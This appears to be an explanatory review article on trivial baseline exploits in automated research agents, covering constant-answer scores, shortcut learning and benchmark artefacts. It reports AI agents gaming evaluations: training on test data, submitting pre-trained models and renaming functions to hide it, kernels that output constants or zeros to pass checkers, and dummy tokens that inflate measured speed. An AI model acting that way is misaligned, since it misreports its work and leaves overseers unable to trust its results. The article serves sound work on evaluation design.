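# Trivial baseline exploits as a signal of reward hacking in automated research agents

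## Automated research agents, their scores and the role of baselines

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes methods, runs experiments and revises its methods with little human help, usually to raise a score. Most are large language models that use a computer to write code, train other models and read the literature. An agent can sometimes score highly with a trivial strategy, which uses none of the ability or research the task is meant to test. Examples include giving the same answer to every question or returning the starting material unchanged. A trivial baseline exploit occurs when an agent gains credit for a research objective through such a strategy.

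Automatic search for better models is older than these agents. For years, Google, Microsoft and other companies have used AutoML, software that tries variations of a model's design or settings and keeps the ones that work. AutoML usually generates these variations at random or with evolutionary algorithms. In an agent, a language model picks the next change, and it can read a paper, form a hypothesis and write the code to test it.

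In March 2026, for example, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early employee of OpenAI, left an agent to work for two days on training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11% (Kahn, *The Karpathy Loop*, 2026). The set-up needed only a file that the agent could edit, a single metric and a time limit for each experiment.

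Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. For example, an agent might double the learning rate, see the score go up, and keep the new rate while it tries its next idea.

### One turn of the research loop

Agents now do the same with alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, released by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One of these failures was sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated belief even when it is false.

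The agent begins each turn of the loop by reading a briefing, a survey of earlier methods that four other agents compiled before the run, and a leaderboard of everything tried so far. The briefing defines the failure as a specific behaviour, lists the rules, and names the benchmarks that count (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule), along with the target model's current score on each. The agent then searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper without results.

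One of these papers, on sycophancy, proposed following the target model's answer to a question with a challenge such as "Are you sure?". The same model then writes two continuations, one that stands by the answer and one that gives way. Training then makes the first continuation more probable relative to the second.

Before training starts, a monitor, here a second copy of Claude that reads the code, checks that the method uses no benchmark data and does not copy the outputs of a stronger model. If the monitor approves, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submits the result to a separate evaluator, which runs the benchmarks and returns scores. The scores go onto the leaderboard and into a forum, where four other agents working on the same failure can read them and reuse the code. The agent then starts over in a fresh session, with a file of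 notes on what it has already tried. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. Across all runs, the agents wrote up 1,601 methods.

### Who computes the score, and what the agent can see

Other research tasks work differently, and these differences determine which trivial strategies are open to an agent. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 tasks that each start from a correct but deliberately poor program, such as a slow sorting routine or a badly tuned training script. The agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports an earlier Anthropic experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher.

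| | What the agent submits | What computes the score | What the agent sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | An improved program | A sealed test program, at the end | The code and a local evaluation script | The final test inputs and the human reference solution |
| Wen and colleagues | Predictions for the test items | A remote server that holds the right answers | A score after every submission, without limit | The right answers for the training and test items |
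| Chen and colleagues | A trained model | A separate evaluator | Benchmark names, starting scores and a score after every submission | The test items and one entire benchmark |

If a task asks only for predictions, the server cannot check how they were produced, so a correct guess counts as much as the output of a well-trained model. Chen and colleagues asked for a trained model instead, reasoning that an agent would then have to improve the model and could not simply fit its answers to the test. This requirement rules out many shortcuts, though a model can still learn an overly simple rule during training.

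Evaluators keep held-out data from the agent and use them only to test its result. In the sycophancy runs, the agents tried to raise scores on benchmarks whose names they knew. The evaluators then tested the leading methods on SYCON-Bench, a benchmark the agents had never seen, in which a user pushes back over several turns.

Even when the test items are hidden, an agent that gets a score after each of several hundred submissions learns something about the test from the scores alone. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that, with unlimited submissions, their test set was in effect a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues hid both the test items and the scores of their unseen benchmark from the agents. But they used those scores themselves to pick which of the leading methods to examine further, so they too treated the benchmark as a validation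 set for that purpose. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit that uses models to invent difficult conversations and to grade how the target model behaves in them.

An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source or difficulty than the training data. A method that depends on quirks of the training data can pass a test on ordinary held-out data, which may share all of those quirks, but it is more likely to fail an out-of-distribution test. For coding, Wen and colleagues trained models on easy to medium problems and ran this test on problems rated medium-hard or above.

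### Proxies and reward hacking

All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the goal people care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. A sycophancy benchmark is a proxy for how a model will treat real users who are wrong.

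Researchers use proxies because the real goal is slow, expensive or impossible to measure thousands of times. A proxy may track the goal well until someone tries to increase it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, the amount of bleach an office-cleaning robot uses might ordinarily correlate with how well it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may score highest by pouring it down the drain.

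Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The standard source for the term is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it for "easy" solutions that formally maximise an objective but go against the spirit of what its designer wanted. The bleach example comes from this paper, as does the example of a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. The robot's behaviour is a clear case of a trivial strategy, because it collects the full reward without doing any cleaning.

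This working definition is broad. It does not require that the agent knew the designer would object, though some researchers prefer narrower definitions that do. It also covers many exploits that are not trivial, such as breaking into the grading software to find the answers, which takes real skill. But a researcher who openly runs a trivial strategy and reports its score is not reward hacking, and the result is useful.

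### What baselines are for

A score means little without a baseline, a reference score to compare it with. Suppose a model gets 60% on a multiple-choice test, and the baseline is blind guessing. With four options per question, guessing earns about 25%, so the model did far better than chance. With two options, guessing earns about 50%, so 60% is a much weaker result.

Research tasks often build a baseline into the score itself. Chen and colleagues measure, for each benchmark, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

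share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the target model's score before any training, and 1 is a perfect score. On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577. A trained model that reached 0.79 would have closed half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and an unchanged model would score zero. The agent's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of the n shares). If a method closes half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average is 0.375 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot make up for ignoring a difficult benchmark by doing well on the easy ones.

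Xu and colleagues place the zero point at the program the agent receives. For tasks about speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time / new time) / log(starting time / reference time)

where the reference is a solution written by a human expert. If the original program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 1, an agent that gets the time down to 10 seconds earns 0.25, and one that matches the expert earns 0.5. The score stays at zero until the agent beats the starting program, so handing the program back as it came earns nothing.

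Both formulas give no credit for changing nothing, which is the laziest strategy, but they do not rule out other lazy strategies. A score above zero shows that the submission did better than the starting point, but not how. Chen and colleagues were plainly aware of this, since their briefing told the agents that refusing, hedging or always rejecting could not raise the score.

Another baseline is a well-tuned earlier method, which shows whether a new method improves on existing ones. In the weak-to-strong experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four such methods by hand to give the agents strong baselines to beat. A trivial baseline is the score that a trivial strategy earns, and it shows whether a task requires the ability in question at all. It usually takes the least computation of these baselines, but it is easy to leave out because nobody regards the strategy as a competitor.

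Without a trivial baseline, researchers may not notice that a method does no more than a one-sentence rule, even if it beats the starting model and every published alternative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a similar case in the weak-to-strong experiment, where one agent skipped the weak teacher on mathematics problems and had the strong model always pick the most common answer.

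If an agent's result is no better than a trivial strategy's, or comes from using one, what can we conclude about the task, the result and the agent?

The task may not measure what its designers believed it did, in which case earlier scores on it are also in doubt, including those of honest methods. The reported number may be accurate without being a meaningful finding. The agent is the hardest part to judge, because the same submission could come from an agent that misread its instructions, one that did whatever raised the score, or one that knew the designers would object and went ahead. Amodei and colleagues argued that objectives go wrong for general reasons, for instance because a system can observe its goal only imperfectly, and not just because particular designers are incompetent. Even where the design is at fault, that does not establish what the agent would do on a better task.

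### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Until recently a trivial exploit mostly spoiled a benchmark result, but now it could end up in the training of a widely used model. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If a gain like that came from a trivial strategy, a developer could mistake an unsafe model for a safe one.

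Anthropic hands this work to agents for speed. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, if safety work is to keep pace. The company also cautions that audits such as Petri remain proxies for real-world misalignment. Agents do best on problems with a single objective measure of success, where hill-climbing also puts the most pressure on that measure.

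Better agents will not necessarily make this easier. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train language models further, some agents trained on the test data, and others submitted a model that someone else had already trained. The more capable agents seemed better at finding such exploits, and some renamed functions to disguise what they had done. Rogero found that studies disagree on whether more capable models reward hack more often, although the hacking methods have become more sophisticated.

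Nobody can rerun 1,601 methods by hand, so people rely on the score to decide which few to examine closely. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can raise their scores without overfitting.

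## Majority-class and other constant answers, and the scores they earn

A score on such an evaluation is easier to judge if we know the score an answer would get if it ignored the question. For tasks with two possible labels, simple arithmetic gives that score.

Suppose a test asks whether each of 1,000 computer programs is correct, and 900 of them are. If "correct" is the positive label, the positive rate p is 0.9. Several kinds of predictor can take this test without reading a program:

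- A majority-class predictor gives every item the most common label, so it calls every program correct.
- A base-rate predictor reports the probability p for every item, here a 90% chance of being correct.
- A random guesser labels items by chance. It might toss a fair coin for each program, or pick 90% of the programs at random and call those correct.

All of these predictors except the coin-tosser require some knowledge of p, which an agent can often get easily. If it submits "positive" for every item and gets back an accuracy of 0.9, it has learned from one submission that the positive rate is 0.9.

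### What "always positive" earns

On this test, a predictor that always answers "positive" gets 900 true positives and 100 false positives. Its accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, is therefore p.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the predictor finds). Always answering "positive" gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

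F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

Some metrics give a constant no credit. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, here (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often the predictor uses each label:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a share p of the items are positive, a predictor that always answers "positive" has accuracy p. Its expected chance agreement with the correct labels is also p, so its kappa is 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A constant predictor gives every item the same score, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5.

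Log loss applies to predictors that report probabilities. For each item, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. A predictor that always reports the probability q has an average loss of

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is zero at q = p, so the base rate is the best constant to report. Reporting certainty is the worst, because a single negative item makes the loss infinite.

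| Metric | Constant answer | Formula | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Positive" | p | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| F1 | "Positive" | 2p / (1 + p) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | "Positive" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | "Positive" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AUROC | Any constant | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Log loss | Probability p | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0 |

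Random guessing does no better than a constant answer. In *The Dutch Draw*, Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) derived the expected score of every predictor that labels some share of the items positive at random. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 and kappa is 0 whatever the share. Accuracy is highest when the predictor always gives the majority label, but F1 is highest when it always answers "positive", even if positives are rare. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) had already proved the F1 result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a test contains *a* positives and the predictor labels *c* items positive at random, the expected F1 is 2pc / (a + c), where *p* is the share of items that are positive. This score increases with *c*.

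The majority-class predictor is therefore not always the highest-scoring trivial strategy. If the test had treated "incorrect" as the positive label, p would be 0.1. Labeling every program "correct", the majority label, would then earn an F1 of 0, and labeling every program "incorrect" would earn 0.18.

An agent can also submit a constant answer unintentionally. Most classifiers output a probability, and items above a chosen cutoff count as positive. Lipton and colleagues showed that when the probabilities are accurate, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half of the classifier's best possible F1. A classifier that has learned nothing outputs p, the share of positives, for every item. Half of its best F1 is p / (1 + p), which is less than p, so every item is above the cutoff. An agent that trains a useless classifier and then tunes the cutoff for F1 will therefore submit "positive" for every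 item.

One remedy is to compute F1 as if every dataset had the same positive rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, uses such a calibrated F1. This makes scores comparable across datasets, but with the rate fixed at 0.5, a classifier that always answers "positive" still scores 0.67.

### Rescaled scores and the choice of zero

Chen and colleagues calculated the share of a possible improvement as (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), with the untrained model's score as the baseline. The formula also works with a trivial strategy's score as the baseline, which gives that strategy a rescaled score of zero. Kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline. On the test of 1,000 programs, a model with an accuracy of 0.95 gets a rescaled score of 0.5, because it makes half as many errors as the majority-class predictor.

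When accuracy is rescaled so that the baseline scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, the result depends heavily on the baseline. Bank Marketing, one of the public datasets that van de Bijl and colleagues examined, records which customers accepted an offer from a bank. Only 11.7% of the labels are positive, so always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 0.883. With a baseline of 0.5, which assumes that guessing is right half the time on any yes-no question, this constant answer scores 0.77 and a model with an accuracy of 0.87 scores 0.74. With the correct baseline of 0.883, the constant answer scores 0 and the model scores −0.11. The model may still be useful, since it may find some of the customers who accept, but its accuracy is not evidence of that.

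A trivial baseline can also be set too low. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how to classify the moral values expressed in text, used a baseline that guesses "positive" at random as often as positives occur, so its F1 equals the positive rate. On a task with 19% positives, that baseline scores 0.19, while always answering "positive" would score 0.32. A model with an F1 of 0.30 would therefore beat the published baseline but score below a constant answer.

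Trained models sometimes score lower than a constant answer. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, got a lower F1 than always predicting disease. The test set held only about 30 patients, so the result may be partly luck. The comparison takes almost no effort to run, but most readers would not have thought to ask for it.

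The same problem arises when the zero point is another model's score. The weak-to-strong experiment sets 0 at the weak teacher's score and 1 at the score of a fully supervised strong model. Suppose the teacher had an accuracy of 0.60 and the supervised model 0.90 on a test with 80% positives. Always answering "positive" would score 0.80 and close two-thirds of the gap. Wen and colleagues prevented this on their coding data by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty. A constant answer is right on only half of those items, and knowing a problem's difficulty doesn't help predict the label.

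### Training objectives that a constant can satisfy

Some methods try to draw out what a model already knows by training it without labels. They reward properties that true answers should have, such as consistency, but a constant answer can have those properties too.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. It turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the language model's internal activations on each. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations, then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure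 from this:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything makes this loss zero without having learned anything. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. They noted that this term alone also has a degenerate solution. A probe could minimize it by calling every statement false.

| p⁺ and p⁻ for every question | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
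|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is also a constant answer, "Yes" to every question, and neither loss penalises it. Burns and colleagues rule it out before training the probe by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and doing the same for the "No" statements. Both groups then have the same average, so a linear probe cannot rate all the "Yes" statements as likely and all the "No" statements as unlikely.

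"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe that answers yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activations. On datasets with balanced labels, where a constant answer scores 50%, the probe averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting their answers to an even split. The probe does not reveal which of its two outputs means "Yes", so the paper counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. This raises the trivial baseline slightly, since random guesses scored this way would average about 52% on a test set of 400 items.

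Even when constant answers are excluded, a probe may detect something other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that such probes can detect other prominent features of a text, which may be just as consistent as truth.

A constant answer can also score well when a model labels its own training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that searches for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can infer each label from all the others. If every label is "True", each is easy to infer, so this measure alone favours a constant. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for each logical contradiction, such as labelling two different answers to the same mathematics problem "True".

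As stated, this rule does not forbid labelling every answer "False", since two different answers can both be wrong. The search procedure may help prevent this, because it starts with a few randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time. In practice, the method did not give every answer the same label. Models trained on its labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, on both mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions.

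In the weak-to-strong experiment, where models judged which of two responses was better, one automated research agent built a comparable safeguard into one of its methods. It had a model judge each pair in both orders, then multiplied a measure of how well the two judgements agreed by a measure of confidence. A model that always outputs 0.5 scores zero because its confidence is zero, and a model that always prefers the first response scores zero because its two judgements contradict each other.

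### Constant outputs in agents' submissions

The best-documented constant outputs come from GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, an agent is given a reference program and must write a faster one that does the same thing. A checker runs both on random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs match within a tolerance, and the score is the speedup.

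On some tasks the correct output hardly depended on the input. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, removed 45 of 250 tasks for this and related faults. Some asked for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The mean of *n* shares is always 1/*n*, so a program can return it without reading the numbers.

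*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) reports a kernel that exploited a task of this kind. The task ran a convolution, averaged the results to a single number at each position, and applied a softmax to that number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the generated kernel wrote 1 directly and ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference. Its output was correct for every input, so no comparison of outputs could have rejected it. The task was flawed because its answer did not depend on the convolution it was supposed to test.

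Lange and colleagues found 22 tasks out of 200 on which changing the random input moved the output by less than 0.01. When they excluded the tasks they considered compromised, their own system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Constant outputs explain only part of that drop, because the team excluded many of the tasks for having inefficient reference programs, which an agent can beat without cheating. The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired many of the tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes moving a softmax that came after an average and therefore always produced 1s.

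A constant can also pass when it is wrong, if the correct answer is small enough. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists this as a known exploit and cites public cases on two KernelBench tasks. One normalises groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then takes the mean. The result is zero apart from rounding error, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes the check.

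Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that in 16-bit arithmetic an output of all zeros passed the checker on 4 of the 60 tasks they examined. At that precision, the checker accepts an error of 0.01 however small the correct answer is. One of the 4 tasks is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, where a typical correct value is about 0.0000025.

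Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results had benefited from this gap, though neither returned a pure constant. One computed the softmax over blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers thought it was their best result. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and was credited with a 283x speedup. They investigated it only because the hardware could not run that fast. They had not trained the model against the benchmark, so these errors may have been accidents that the checker rewarded.

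The evidence is thinner outside kernel writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must make a language model produce text faster. The agent returns dummy tokens while the benchmark is running, which raises the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. This example comes from a catalogue of hacks that Li, Jin and colleagues used to build a test for monitors. They inserted the hacks themselves in 128 of the test's 169 trajectories, so the catalogue is a better guide to which hacks are possible than to how often they happen. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that explicitly allowed agents to game the scorer, in which a few submissions relied on constant predictions or fixed outputs.

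An agent can also exploit the base rate without giving a constant answer. Li and colleagues list a hack in which an agent knows that a test set has equal numbers of each class and forces its predictions to match. Burns and colleagues openly made a similar adjustment to give their own method a stronger baseline to beat. Adjusting their models' answers to an even split raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

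No clear public case is known of a research agent earning credit by submitting the most common label for every item in a classification task. The agent in the weak-to-strong experiment came close by choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, but its output changed from one problem to the next, so it was not a majority-class predictor.

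## Shortcut learning and benchmark artefacts

A constant answer ignores the question. Another trivial strategy is to use a word or pattern in part of the question that happens to go with the right answer, and ignore the rest. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that this strategy earned high scores on several well-regarded datasets, and that some trained models had learned it without anyone intending them to.

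Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought these cases together. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. In one of their examples, a neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Several rules are possible:

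| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by the object's location | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by the object's shape | Works | Works | Works |

The network learned to label pictures by the object's location. The link between location and label is the benchmark artefact, an accidental regularity in the data that reveals the right answer. The rule that uses this link is the shortcut. Only an out-of-distribution test, in this case the pictures with moved objects, can distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

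Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning in animals too, with rats that seemed to distinguish subtly different colours in a maze but were smelling the paint on the walls. They advise researchers never to credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its performance, and to check by testing simple baselines that lack the ability.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers

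Much of the early evidence came from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. Nobody should be able to label the hypothesis without reading the premise.

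In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input predictor, a model that sees only part of each item, which should not be enough to answer it. The classifier used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

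The artefacts came from how the dataset was made. Crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many used the quickest method. To contradict a caption, they added a word such as "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping, and to write a neutral sentence, they added a reason for what was happening. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

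Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier clearly beat the majority class on six of them. Five of the ten show the range of results:

| Dataset | Number of labels | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
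| SPR | 2 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SICK | 3 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| ADD-1 | 2 | 85.3% | 85.3% |

On SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published result, 80.6%, which came from a model that used both sentences. On SICK, ADD-1 and two other datasets, it learned to give every item the majority label, so its score equals the majority-class baseline. Poliak and colleagues recommended using the hypothesis-only score as the baseline wherever it is higher than the majority-class score. A model that scores 69% on SNLI, double the majority-class rate, may still not be using the premises.

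*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artefacts in inference datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did well on another's, which suggests that the models produce some of the same artefacts. This matters for research agents because they often use a language model to write their training data.

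Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that read both sentences use these artefacts. They divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. The best of three leading models was right on 93.4% of the easy items and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but the easy items may also be easier for someone who reads both sentences, and 72.7% is a good score on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

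### Tests on which the shortcut fails

A more direct approach is to build test items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it.

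McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence templates and used them to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The pairs cover the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and fails on the rest, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

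"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether models follow a simple rule: if all the words of one sentence appear in another, the second implies the first. It tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. All four were almost always right on pairs where the rule gave the correct answer. Where it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object.

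*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test on which BERT had done surprisingly well. Each item gives a claim, a reason, and two possible assumptions, and the model must pick the one that connects the reason to the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason might be that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

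BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained humans. But when Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the assumptions alone, its best run still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct in 61% of those items.

They then balanced the cue by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct. Each assumption was right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helped. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance. This is stronger evidence than the 71%, because here BERT received the whole argument and still could not pick the correct assumption.

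The best-known medical case is a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 scans from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the scans were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A separate network identified which hospital a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time.

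On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, a predictor that ignored the scan and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861. The figure is this high because about 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. If we draw one pneumonia scan and one other scan at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, in which case the predictor ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

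The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. On scans from a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues also varied the training data. They kept the overall pneumonia rate fixed but made the rate at one hospital about ten times the rate at the other. A network trained on this data did better than one trained on equal rates on new scans from those two hospitals, but not on scans from Indiana.

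Zech and colleagues were looking for this kind of failure, but they added the trivial baseline, a hospital-only predictor, only after external reviewers had read their analysis.

### Current benchmarks without the question or the image

The models in these studies are long obsolete, but current benchmarks have artefacts too. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where random guessing would score about 25%.

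Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before choosing an answer without seeing the question. In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. The missing question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

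Most of the reasoning was less superficial than this. The models often ruled out options that were false in themselves, or guessed the question and answered that. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model got the right answer, but only 9% of the time when it got the wrong one. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that some guesses came from questions the models had seen in training. But working out a hidden question takes knowledge and reasoning, so a high score without the question does not always come from a trivial strategy.

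Multiple-choice options also help models that see the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-response formats on 850 pairs of answers to questions about a single day's news. Six chatbots averaged 86.9% with options and about 70% when they had to write their own answers. The chatbots ranked the same in both formats, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that several models changed rank when they answered without options. Options may therefore inflate every score without changing the ranking, but evaluators cannot assume that the ranking will stay the same.

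*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a way to measure part of this inflation. It pools the options of several questions, so a model answering five questions with four options each must choose every answer from all 20 options. A blind guess is right one time in 20 instead of one in four. A model that recognises the right answer still answers correctly, provided no other option in the pool also fits, but one that chose the least implausible of four options may now prefer an option from another question. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

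Benchmarks of visual understanding have a similar weakness, since a model can often answer without the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested a medical language model on questions about chest X-rays without showing it the X-rays. The model answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for a smaller model from the same family that did see the X-rays. Another text-only model answered "Yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present, which is nearly a constant answer.

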